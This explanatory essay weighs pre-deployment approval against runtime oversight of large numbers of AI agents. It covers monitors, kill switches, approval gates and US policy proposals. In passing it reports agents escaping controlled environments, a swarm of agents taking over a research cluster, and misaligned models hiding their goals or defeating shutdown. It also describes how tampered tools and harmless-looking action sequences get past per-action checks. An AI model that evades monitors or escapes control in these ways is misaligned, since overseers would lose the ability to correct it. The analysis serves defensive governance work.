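# Approval before deployment or oversight during use: which can keep up with very large numbers of AI agents

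## What can be approved, what can be watched, and how many agents there are

An AI agent is software in which an AI model pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a payment system. Unlike a chatbot that only drafts a letter, an agent can also send it. Most agents so far write and test software, though companies also use them for administration, customer service and finance. People can keep an agent's behaviour within bounds in two broad ways. They can examine it before it starts work and decide whether to approve it, or they can watch it while it works and stop it when it goes wrong. People disagree about how well each method can keep up once there are thousands or millions of agents.

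### A bank that opens accounts with agents

*We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a bank whose agents take on new clients by verifying identities, pulling credit histories and flagging compliance risks. Suppose the bank bought this software from a vendor, which built it on a model from an AI laboratory.

The AI model is the trained system that produces text or decisions. The bank's agent runs on the laboratory's model, as do a great many agents for other customers. The agent is the vendor's product, which adds instructions, a memory and tools to the model. When an applicant fills in the form, the software starts a copy of the agent for that one application. This running copy, called an agent instance, may exist for only a few minutes. An action is a single use of a tool, such as querying the credit register or creating the account.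 The laboratory and the vendor are providers, meaning firms that supply an AI system, and the bank is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses it.

Suppose 3,000 people apply on one Monday and each application takes twenty actions. The bank then has one model, one agent, 3,000 agent instances and 60,000 actions. The bank could fairly say it runs one agent or 3,000, and this ambiguity causes a lot of confusion in the debate.

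### Release, deployment, action

An approval gate is a point at which a model, deployment or action must wait until a person, an authority or an automated check permits it. The bank's software is subject to such gates at three levels.

At the release gate, the laboratory decides whether its model may go to customers at all (a public authority could hold this power too). Nobody at this stage needs to know that the bank exists. At the deployment gate, the bank decides whether this particular agent may open accounts, which systems it may reach and under what limits. Approval of the model does not settle that. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, notes that an agent's autonomy depends on how someone has configured the system, and that its tools define the range of things it can do. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, make the same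 separation in terms of authority. Even a perfectly aligned agent needs limits on its authority, they argue, because alignment belongs to the model and authority belongs to the deployment. (Both work for Aurite AI, which builds a control system of the kind they recommend. Most of it runs in private pilots, and they present a design, with no measured results.)

Release and deployment approvals are both pre-deployment approvals, granted before the agent starts work. They can also be type approvals, in which one decision covers every copy of a design, as with a car model. On the bank's busy Monday, all 3,000 instances start work under permissions that the laboratory and the bank gave earlier, perhaps months before.

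The action gate differs in that it can close 60,000 times in a day. It is often a permission prompt, in which the agent asks its user to approve one action. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic set up this gate in Claude Duet, an agent that works in a person's connected accounts while that person is away. The user must approve each payment and each new account, and the request shows the proposed action, its destination and its content. The agent may not trade securities or move money between bank accounts, even if the user would approve. Anthropic concedes that the arrangement is vulnerable to approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate. However, a gate need not precede every action. In one survey of people who deploy agents, which Stein cites, 68% typically let their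 agents take no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

Gates at this level can also check details that a general permission leaves open. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that a network rule may let an agent reach the payment system without specifying which payments it may make. The bank usually has to decide about a specific recipient, amount or class of record.

### Recording, detecting, intervening

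Runtime oversight means recording, checking and, where needed, stopping what an agent does while it is in use. Srikumar and Nguyen split it into observing the agents, detecting failures and intervening before things go wrong.

A full record of the bank's Monday would include every model call, reasoning step, tool use and exchange with another agent. Srikumar and Nguyen think the cost of keeping and processing all that would be impractical. The data is also split among several parties who do not share it. In the example, the laboratory might hold the text that went through its model, the vendor the sequence of tool calls, and the bank its own ledger entries.

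Detecting means finding trouble in the record, and some trouble shows only when a check compares the actions of many instances. If forty instances each open an account at the same address in one afternoon, that may be fraud, even though one new account there would mean little. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (November 2026) describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a product that looks for harmful patterns across many requests that may each appear harmless. With this product, the laboratory and the deployer divide the work. The customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account, an automated system analyses them and flags suspicious behaviour, and the customer's security team investigates. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations.

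Interventions range from blocking one action to shutting down every instance. Oswal and Cadeddu describe a system with a kill switch. Each agent must ask for authorisation before each action, and the system checks the switch every time, so an order to stop takes effect at the agent's next action rather than when its login credential expires.

That last mechanism, the automated check, is hard to classify as either approval or oversight. It is software, often itself a model, that examines an agent's action and allows, blocks or flags it. If it runs before the action, it is an approval gate, because the action has to wait for permission. It is also part of runtime oversight, because the agent is already in use. Claude Duet illustrates this overlap by using an automated check to compare each action with the user's intent, alongside prompts that go to a person. Oswal and Cadeddu care more about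 the timing than the label, and write that an authorisation that comes after the effect "is not a control but a report". The claim that approval cannot scale could therefore mean approval by people, approval before deployment, or every kind of gate.

Two numbers measure how well a check works. Its miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks or flags. At the bank, a miss might be opening an account for a fraudster, and a false alarm might be making an honest applicant wait.

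### Counting agents

A company may not know how many agents it has, because anyone who can call an API, the interface through which one program uses another, can create an agent. Oswal and Cadeddu treat the number as something to measure, since nobody keeps a reliable list. They suggest comparing the code that constructs agents, the deployments that run them and the credentials that systems have issued to them. Where these don't match, there are probably unregistered agents. A workload that holds a credential but doesn't appear in any code is more worrying than an agent that someone wrote but never ran.

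Anthropic published the most detailed of the available counts in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* report the main figures. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic, which sells agent software, counted these agents itself, but it plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor such figures.

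The 30,000 figure counts instances running at any one time, so the total for the month depends on how long each one ran. It would be some 22 million if each ran for an hour, and under a million if each ran for a full day. The number of actions is easier to estimate. Mint reports that every action passes through an automated monitor before execution, usually within seconds, and that the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions in August. That is about 370 a second or, if all of them came from the same platform, one every 80 seconds or so for each running agent. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in the month. The block rate doesn't show how many of the blocked decisions were dangerous or how many dangerous ones went through. A second system reads the transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 cases a week reach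 a person.

Other sources use different measures. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) measured hours and found that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company worked six times as many hours as employees. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents and found that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, was working on its own for longer than before. Output is another measure. Claude Code alone makes 2.6 million public commits (saved changes to program code) a week on GitHub, or 4.5% of the public total, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. OpenAI tracks the number of experiments per active experimenter among its researchers,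 which reached a record in August 2026. The company links this to the adoption of Codex, its coding agent, but notes that its computing power grew considerably over the same period.

Surveys usually count organisations rather than agents, so a bank with a single trial agent and a bank with 3,000 instances a day would each count once. In a survey that Anthropic published, 57% of organisations said they deploy agents for multi-stage work, including 16% that use them for processes spanning several teams, and 81% planned to take on more complex uses in 2026. The 81% figure reflects intentions reported to a company that would profit from them, and it doesn't forecast how many agents there will be.

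These figures are a poor basis for estimating the number of agents worldwide. Most come from a single company that sells agents, and its staff probably use them far more than an ordinary firm's would. The figures do show that one company can run tens of thousands of agents at once and put an automated check before each action they take.

### From reading to acting

The number of agents would matter less if they only looked things up. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that time is short partly because the share of "action" tools, which let an agent edit files, run code or carry out transactions, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. That figure comes from Stein's study and measures something narrower than it seems to.

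Stein works at the UK government's AI Security Institute and at the University of Oxford. The study covers tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside systems. Developers publish small programs called MCP servers, each offering an agent one or more tools. Stein gathered 73,338 possible servers from GitHub and from Smithery, a registry of such servers, then removed duplicates, servers that no GitHub user had starred, and entries that were documentation or unrelated code. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the tools into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which plan or calculate; and action tools, which change something outside the agent. As a check, fourteen people each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time.

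The 27% and the 65% are shares of downloads. Stein could match 3,854 of the servers, with 42,498 tools, to monthly download counts from NPM and PyPI, the registries from which programmers install JavaScript and Python packages. Among published tools, counted equally, 36% are for action and 51% for perception. The shares differ because some action tools are downloaded far more than the rest. General-purpose tools, such as those that operate a browser or a whole computer, make up 14% of published tools but 45% of downloads, and Stein attributes the rise mainly to them.

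Stein measured downloads, which record installations, and did not observe whether any agent then called the tools. The counts omit cached copies, private mirrors and the ready-made connectors inside products such as Anthropic's chatbot, so they may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. About 90% of downloads are of software-related tools. The data also begin in the month the protocol appeared, when there was hardly a market to measure. However, Stein found the same patterns among servers from registered companies such as PayPal and Stripe, and these servers account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads. The shift towards tools that act therefore looks real among developers, but how large it is in banks or hospitals is unknown. Most action tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files. Tools for financial transactions are a fast-growing exception, which Stein tracked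 in a trial project with the UK's financial authorities.

One side argues that approval before deployment cannot keep up with so many agents, and that control has to come from recording, checking and stopping them while they act. The other side argues that approval is still necessary, or that oversight during use will also fail unless it has its own rules, funding and accountability.

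## The case for approval before deployment

Most supporters of approval before deployment want someone outside the laboratory to decide whether a powerful model may be released to customers, and they often cite drug regulation as the example to follow. A drug company runs trials at its own expense and gives the results to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can refuse to let it sell the drug. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, drew on the FDA to propose similar scrutiny of AI models. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, also drew on the FDA in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), use the term approval regulation for a system in which the state requires a minimum of experiments and grants a licence based partly or wholly on their results.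 They warn that simply copying the FDA's system would suit AI badly, partly because it is hard to define the product and partly because nobody can yet estimate how likely the harms are.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The bank can often recover a payment that its agent sends to the wrong account, but it cannot take back a client file that the agent has posted on the web. A laboratory also cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone may have kept a copy. Oversight that begins at the first sign of damage comes too late for both the file and the model. An automated check might have blocked the posting of the file, but checks on an agent's actions don't help once strangers have the model and can run it without them.

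People who press this argument usually fear much larger losses. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks it more likely than not that, without more time for testing, companies will produce superintelligent systems that are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their makers did not intend, and that can hide this. He therefore wants the race to slow down while models are still near human level. Monitoring for misbehaviour during use would be of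 little help if a model behaved well until nobody could stop it.

A review before release is worth having when p × q × L is greater than D, where p is the probability that the model would cause a disaster if released, q is the probability that the review would detect the danger, L is the loss from the disaster and D is the cost of the delay. Suppose one model in a thousand would cause a disaster and the review would detect one in ten of those. The review would be worthwhile if the disaster cost more than 10,000 times as much as the delay, which is plausible for a pandemic but unlikely for a billing error. L should include only losses that oversight after release would have failed to prevent. If q is close to zero, the size of L hardly matters, so the argument depends on tests that can detect the danger.

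### Who has to prove what

The laboratory knows how it trained a model, holds the test results and chooses what to publish. Outsiders may not even know that the model exists. Wiblin thinks Congress should put basic questions to company staff under oath, including which models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are training, how much computing power they are using, and whether any company held back safety test results because they were embarrassing.

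Approval places the burden of proof on the party that has the evidence. A laboratory that withholds its results gets no licence, whereas if the law applies only after harm, the laboratory can keep selling while investigators try to find out what it knew. According to the AI Now Institute, FDA rules also lead companies to produce information that would otherwise not exist. A drug company would have little reason to pay for a large trial if it could sell the drug without one.

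Supporters also doubt that voluntary restraint can achieve the same result. In a statement, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders notes that Meta and OpenAI promised to stop development if their systems outgrew their safeguards, and that Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. It accuses all three of failing to act on those commitments. The accusation comes from a political opponent, but the case for a licence doesn't depend on the companies acting in bad faith. A company that pauses alone falls behind its competitors, while a licensing rule would hold all of them back at once. Wiblin says the companies are begging for this extra time.

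### Acting before there are customers

A regulator can also refuse a product more easily before it earns money and other organisations depend on it. In the summer of 2026, the US government made Anthropic suspend models that were already in use. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, writes that the shutdown affected every downstream customer, and that these customers learned without warning that a government decision could switch off a critical vendor. Universities, health systems and banks all build on such models. If the government had refused permission before release, the refusal would have hurt mainly Anthropic. The suspension went ahead, so officials evidently keep some leverage after release, but to use it they have to be willing to harm everyone who relies on the model.

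Supporters argue that approval before deployment can keep up with large numbers of agents because those agents run on only a few models. One decision about the laboratory's model would cover all 3,000 instances that the bank runs on its busy Monday, along with every other customer's agents. The reviewer's workload grows with the number of models that laboratories want to release, regardless of how many agents run on each one.

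This is a good answer about workload, but it leaves open how much a single decision can cover. De Mooy considers review before release reasonable in principle, but notes that further training can change what a model can do after the original run. She also thinks that the capabilities that matter come increasingly from several models interacting, which a review of one model would miss. Approval before release also doesn't control what happens inside the laboratory. Anthropic's tens of thousands of internal agents can act before any customer sees the model they run on, and Wiblin mentions a hack in which a swarm of AI agents took over a research cluster at OpenAI. Some supporters therefore want laboratories to seek permission before training a model as well as before releasing it.

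### The American review, step by step

The United States has had a voluntary federal review of new models since the summer of 2026. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Section 3 gave several agencies sixty days to set up the review procedure.

They first had to develop classified tests for advanced cyber capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold.

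If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the government and the developer choose together. These partners receive the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and utilities. A public launch could come after this limited release.

The order gives the government no power to refuse a release. Under clause 3(c), the section does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The review also covers only cyber capabilities, which is much less than most advocates of approval want. A model that was poor at hacking would never become a covered frontier model, even if an agent running on it could ruin a bank's clients.

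The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how a voluntary review might fail. Major developers may decline to take part, officials may draw the criteria too narrowly, or the 30 days may be too short to find the risks. Storing sensitive details of models on federal systems also gives attackers a new target. But the review gives agencies time to test a model for offensive and defensive uses before the public can use it. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray suggests that the order matters more than its voluntary form implies, because it is the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment and it creates lasting structures.

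### Why critics call it a licence

Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. The phrase seems to conflict with clause 3(c), but events after the order explain it.

Within about two months of the signing, an export-control order, meant to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, had shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages over two weeks, at first only to organisations with approved access. De Mooy found no published criteria or defined timelines for this process. She also saw no legal basis for it, only government pressure and laboratories that had probably decided resisting would be worse for them than complying.

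A developer that has watched a competitor lose its products for nineteen days may not regard the next request for access as optional. But two episodes are thin evidence of a settled system, and the executive order itself forced neither company to do anything. De Mooy acknowledges that such an order cannot create binding duties unless it enforces powers that Congress has already granted. She adds that companies also benefit from taking part because they can tell customers that a model has completed the government's review. The arrangement is probably best described as voluntary review, with a threat from other laws in the background.

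### Secrecy and political discretion

Keeping the rules for approval secret invites suspicion that officials favour their friends. In August the White House said it would keep the framework secret, and Conner wrote in mid-October that it was still unpublished. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. According to De Mooy, roughly 100 organisations have early access to models, and nobody has published how they qualified. She calls this an industrial policy without accountability, because researchers and smaller firms have no standing to ask for the same treatment.

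The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outsider can catch an error. The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres take no money from the developers whose models they would assess, and they already have secure facilities and contracts with the department. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants the standards agency NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners.

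De Mooy thinks a reviewer of AI models could publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review and keep the tests themselves secret. US export rules have done something similar for decades, publishing technical limits, such as the key length of encryption software, while the government's methods of assessment remained classified. Each review would end in one of a fixed list of decisions, with written reasons and a right of appeal to another authority. The public would get yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

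These proposals answer the objection fairly well, because it applies to how this administration runs its review, not to approval in general. Medicines regulators refuse products under published rules, and companies can appeal. Supporters could even cite the events of 2026 as a reason for a licensing law, because without one the government still held back models, and did so without standards that a court or competitor could examine.

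### Delay, and what happens when time runs out

The length of the review was the main point of bargaining. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, compares the signed order with a draft from May. The draft allowed up to 90 days, some industry officials had pushed for 14, and the signed order allows 30. None of these periods is long by the standards of medicine, but during a 30-day review a developer can lose a month of sales, and defenders go without a model that might have helped them find weaknesses in their own systems.

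The GPT-5.6 release showed that even the 30-day figure is uncertain. De Mooy points out that the order doesn't say when the period starts, what would justify extending it, or what happens when it ends. She proposes a firm maximum, after which a model would be released by default. To hold it longer, a government would have to name a legal power and give its reasons.

De Mooy's rule would protect developers from indefinite delay, but it partly reverses the burden of proof that supporters of approval care about. A company may not sell a drug while the medicines regulator is still deciding. Under her rule, a model would be released if the reviewer had not finished by the deadline, however incomplete the evidence. People who fear irreversible harm more than official obstruction should prefer the medical default. Much then depends on whether the reviewer has enough staff to finish on time.

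### The reviewer's means

The US government's centre for testing AI models is small, with a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of that of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and is now called CAISSI. According to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop issuing public reports of its assessments days after Trump signed the order. Without those reports, outsiders can't judge the centre's work or learn from it.

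The NSA, which decides which models the order covers, is far larger, but it is unclear whether it has put enough people on this task. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on money Congress had already appropriated and does not specify what resources the testing will have. NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release, but they did not include every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests.

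Supporters say that models are few enough for a regulator to examine each one. That may be true, but the regulator would need enough money to do it. A regulator with $10 million would be reviewing companies that can spend far more on a single model, and it would depend on them for much of its evidence. Because it would have too few staff, a default to refusal would create a backlog of models awaiting review, while a default to release would probably lead it to approve models it had barely tested.

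### A permit to train and a permit to release

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further than the executive order. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced it in the Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538. The bill combines a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a permit system, and its supporters and critics often argue about different parts of it.

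The ban covers artificial superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity also counts.

The pause in the House bill applies to "advanced" AI, which the bill generally defines as a system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules.

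After the pause, a company would need the department's authorisation to develop or distribute an advanced model, and then its approval to deploy that model, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, adds that laboratories would have to give the head of the department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. Requiring authorisation before development would address the danger that agents pose inside a laboratory, which a check only at release would miss. Inspections would let the regulator collect its own evidence.

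After release, the department would monitor frontier systems for the rest of their lives and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to defeat a shutdown command. It could also order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or disable it. Even the strictest approval bill in Congress therefore also relies on oversight during use. Individuals who recklessly break certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty that Sanders and Casar compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a ten-year ban from the industry, and a company could lose its authorisation to operate.

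The bill sets a public threshold of 10²⁵ operations, while the executive order has no public number. The threshold is a tenth of the 10²⁶ in an earlier federal rule, so it would cover more models. De Mooy regards computing power as a useful screen, since a company knows the figure before training starts, but as a poor definition of risk. Developers can stay just under the line, and more efficient methods achieve the same capability with less computing power every year. The bill tries to address this by letting the head of the department adjust the threshold annually. Wilkins describes that as total authority to define advanced AI, so the bill would move political discretion to an official who acts under a statute rather than remove it.

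Delay is a more serious problem for this bill than for the executive order. The pause would end only when the department was ready, which would require money from Congress and a Senate-confirmed secretary. A hostile majority could prolong the pause by not funding the department. Many of the bill's supporters would accept a longer pause, because slowing development is one of their aims.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection has some force, because "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" is a low bar for something called superintelligence, and a court might find that existing models meet it. The Standard describes the House bill more narrowly, as covering AI that surpasses human abilities across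 most fields. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who in 2023 urged the Senate to create an AI agency, still supports an agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, but he opposes a permanent ban that only the United States would observe. Congress could pass the permit system without the ban.

### Prospects after the elections

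In early November both versions of the bill were still in committee. Congress also has milder proposals. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025), which went to the same Senate committee as Sanders's bill, would require the Secretary of Energy to set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft, would rely on transparency rules, independent audits and security tests. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in September ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending oversight bills, citing incidents in which autonomous agents had escaped from controlled environments.

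The Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona and an original backer of the House bill, wants a pause, regulation and the ban at the top of the party's agenda from the first day. It is unclear whether its more moderate members will follow her. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

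By Wiblin's count, the Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. He thinks an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, since several Republican senators also want Congress to act. But Trump opposes binding regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted to override, supporters would need eleven more senators and up to forty more representatives. Wiblin doubts that rules strong enough to slow the companies could get that many votes at today's level of concern.

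He expects more from measures that both parties already like, such as stronger protection against the theft of model weights, and perhaps mandatory incident reports and kill switches. None of these would require approval before deployment. But Congress could also fund CAISSI properly through a bill that a president can hardly veto, such as the annual defence bill. With more funding, the centre could test more models before release, even under the voluntary order.

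## The case that approval cannot keep pace

Advocates of runtime oversight make four arguments that approval cannot keep pace, and by approval they usually mean human approval. Agents take more actions than people can review. An agent can change after someone approves it. A series of actions can cause harm even if a reviewer would approve each one. Many agent instances exist for only one task, which leaves no time to register them. Writers often treat these arguments as one, although they apply to different kinds of approval.

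In *Governing AI that actually listens*, an opinion piece for the privacy association IAPP, Mavračić writes that once thousands of agents operate across devices, clouds and borders, "traditional approval workflows become meaningless". Mavračić wants each agent to carry executable rules that allow, block or escalate every decision as it comes up.

### More actions than reviewers

An opinion article in SC Media, a trade publication on computer security, describes human approval of agents' actions as a "fundamental arithmetic problem". The number of reviewers a company needs is

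reviewers = agents × actions per hour × share needing approval × minutes per review ÷ 60

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, each takes 20 actions an hour, 5% of the actions need approval and a review takes one minute. The agents then send 10,000 requests an hour. One person can clear 60, so 167 people must review without pause. If the agents work around the clock and the reviewers work 40 hours a week, the company needs about 700 staff, before holidays and sickness. The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

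| Agents | Actions per agent per hour | Share needing approval | Minutes per review | Reviewers at work at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 5% | 1 | 167 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 5% | 10 | 1,667 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 100% | 1 | 3,333 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.1% | 1 | 4 |

A team of 167 reviewers may not be too large. Each would look after 60 agents and spend one minute on every hour of an agent's work. On the bank's busy Monday, if 5% of the 60,000 actions needed approval, there would be 3,000 requests, which would take 50 hours to review. Six or seven people could do that in a day, and the bank might consider that good value for processing 3,000 applications.

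A minute is probably too short for a real review. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, write that a reviewer has to follow the agent's plan, its earlier actions, the tools it chose and the inputs it gave them, and that agents generate this material faster than people can read it. At ten minutes per review, each person could oversee only six agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that the mismatch is worst for tasks that are easy to perform and hard to verify, and that one person may be legally responsible for more agents than anyone could supervise. Agents also have to wait for their reviewers, and reviewers develop approval fatigue. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the burden of oversight can undermine the reason for using agents, which is that they work on their own.

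Anthropic's figures for August show how the number of reviewers a company needs depends on the share of decisions that require approval. A billion decisions in a month is about 1.3 million an hour. If 5% of them needed a one-minute review, the company would need about 1,100 people reviewing at all times. But its automated monitor blocked only one decision in 47,000, or fewer than 30 an hour, which one person could review. A company can therefore use fewer reviewers by letting software decide most cases, provided the software doesn't let the dangerous ones through.

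Many practitioners expect to move away from approval. In IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026), Vodafone's security chief, Emma Smith, says that keeping a person in the loop won't work in the long run, especially at scale. She was talking about defending computer systems, and others in that field are more cautious: David Boda of Nationwide Building Society would not yet let an agent lead his defences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists human oversight, runtime assurance and interruptibility among ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

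The same arithmetic gives a very different answer for models. If laboratories release 30 models a year and a regulator spends 30 days on each, about 2.5 are under review at a time (30 × 30 ÷ 365). As supporters of approval point out, this figure doesn't depend on the number of agents. There are more deployments than models, but each organisation can review its own. A bank that introduces one new agent a week and spends two weeks reviewing each would have two under review at a time. The volume argument is therefore strong against having people approve actions or instances, but weak against approving models.

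### Approval goes out of date

An approval applies to the agent that the reviewer saw, and the agent may have changed by the time it acts. Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Agentic AI*, give the example of postmark-mcp, a software package that let agents send email. It worked correctly for fifteen releases. Then a single added line silently copied every outgoing email to an attacker, and the package reached hundreds of organisations before it was removed. An organisation that examined any of those fifteen releases would have found nothing wrong.

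Agents offer more openings of this kind than ordinary software does. A model chooses when to use a tool based on the tool's description, and Oswal and Cadeddu point out that editing this description changes the agent's behaviour without changing any code or version number. The address where the agent sends its requests may start to lead to a different model. Some agents also keep a memory between sessions, and an attacker who plants a false entry there can influence later tasks.

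The deployer may itself cause the change. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) cites an account from financial services in which companies gradually relaxed an agent's confirmation requirements and raised its limits. Without anyone deciding on the change as a whole, the agent ended up with the authority of a high-risk system while the companies still governed it as a cautious pilot.

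An agent can be approved again whenever it changes, and software can enforce this. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes a system that takes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the agent's definition when the deployer registers it. The system computes the hash again at the start of every task. If the two differ, it rejects the agent until someone registers the new version. The fact that agents change is therefore an argument against approving them only once, but not against approval that expires when they change.

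The email package also doesn't clearly support watching an agent's actions instead. The agents asked to send ordinary emails to ordinary recipients, and the tool added the extra copy, so a check on each request would probably have let them all through. Oswal and Cadeddu concede that their own controls have this weakness and would identify, authorise and record an agent as usual even if someone had replaced part of it the day before. Catching such a change requires checking the agent's components, and repeating that check while the agent is in use.

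### Harmless steps that leak data

The argument from sequences is the strongest of the four, because it would hold even for a single agent with a tireless reviewer. Suppose the bank's agent opens an applicant's file, writes a short note on the applicant's income and debts, and emails the note to an outside address. The first two actions are a normal part of its job, and the bank allows the third because its agents write to valuers and credit agencies every day. A reviewer who saw each action separately would find no fault with any of them, even though together they leaked the applicant's finances.

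The cause could be a mistake or an attacker who hid an instruction in the applicant's documents. Some harmful sequences of actions involve no sensitive data. Lotfi and colleagues describe a hospital agent that brings forward several discharges. Each is medically justified, but together they break a rule about total observation time. In another example, an agent that allocates capacity on a 5G network repeatedly lowers the priority of the emergency services. Every reallocation passes its local check, but the network misses the deadline for restoring service to them.

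Testing before release can't cover every sequence of steps an agent might take, because the model chooses its steps as it goes and may choose differently the next time. Mitchell and colleagues add that testing many-step behaviour thoroughly costs more than most deployers can afford. They still want people to supervise agents, but with much better tools and working conditions than supervisors have now.

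Ordinary permission systems don't solve the problem either. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, explains that they check each request separately, without reference to earlier ones. If an agent has permission to read files and permission to send email, the system will let it do one after the other. The bank could prevent the leak by withholding one of the two permissions when it approves the deployment, but this would also stop the agent from doing legitimate work that needs both.

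### A policy that judges the path

Kaptein and colleagues turn this argument into a formal definition. A policy is a function π(A, P, s, Σ) with a value between 0 and 1, and its inputs are:

- A, the agent, with details such as its registered purpose and its owner
- P, the path so far, which lists the steps the agent has completed, each with its type, input and output
- s, the action the agent proposes to take next
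- Σ, a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents

The value of π is the probability that action s would break the policy. The same inputs must always give the same value, so an auditor can reproduce the decision later.

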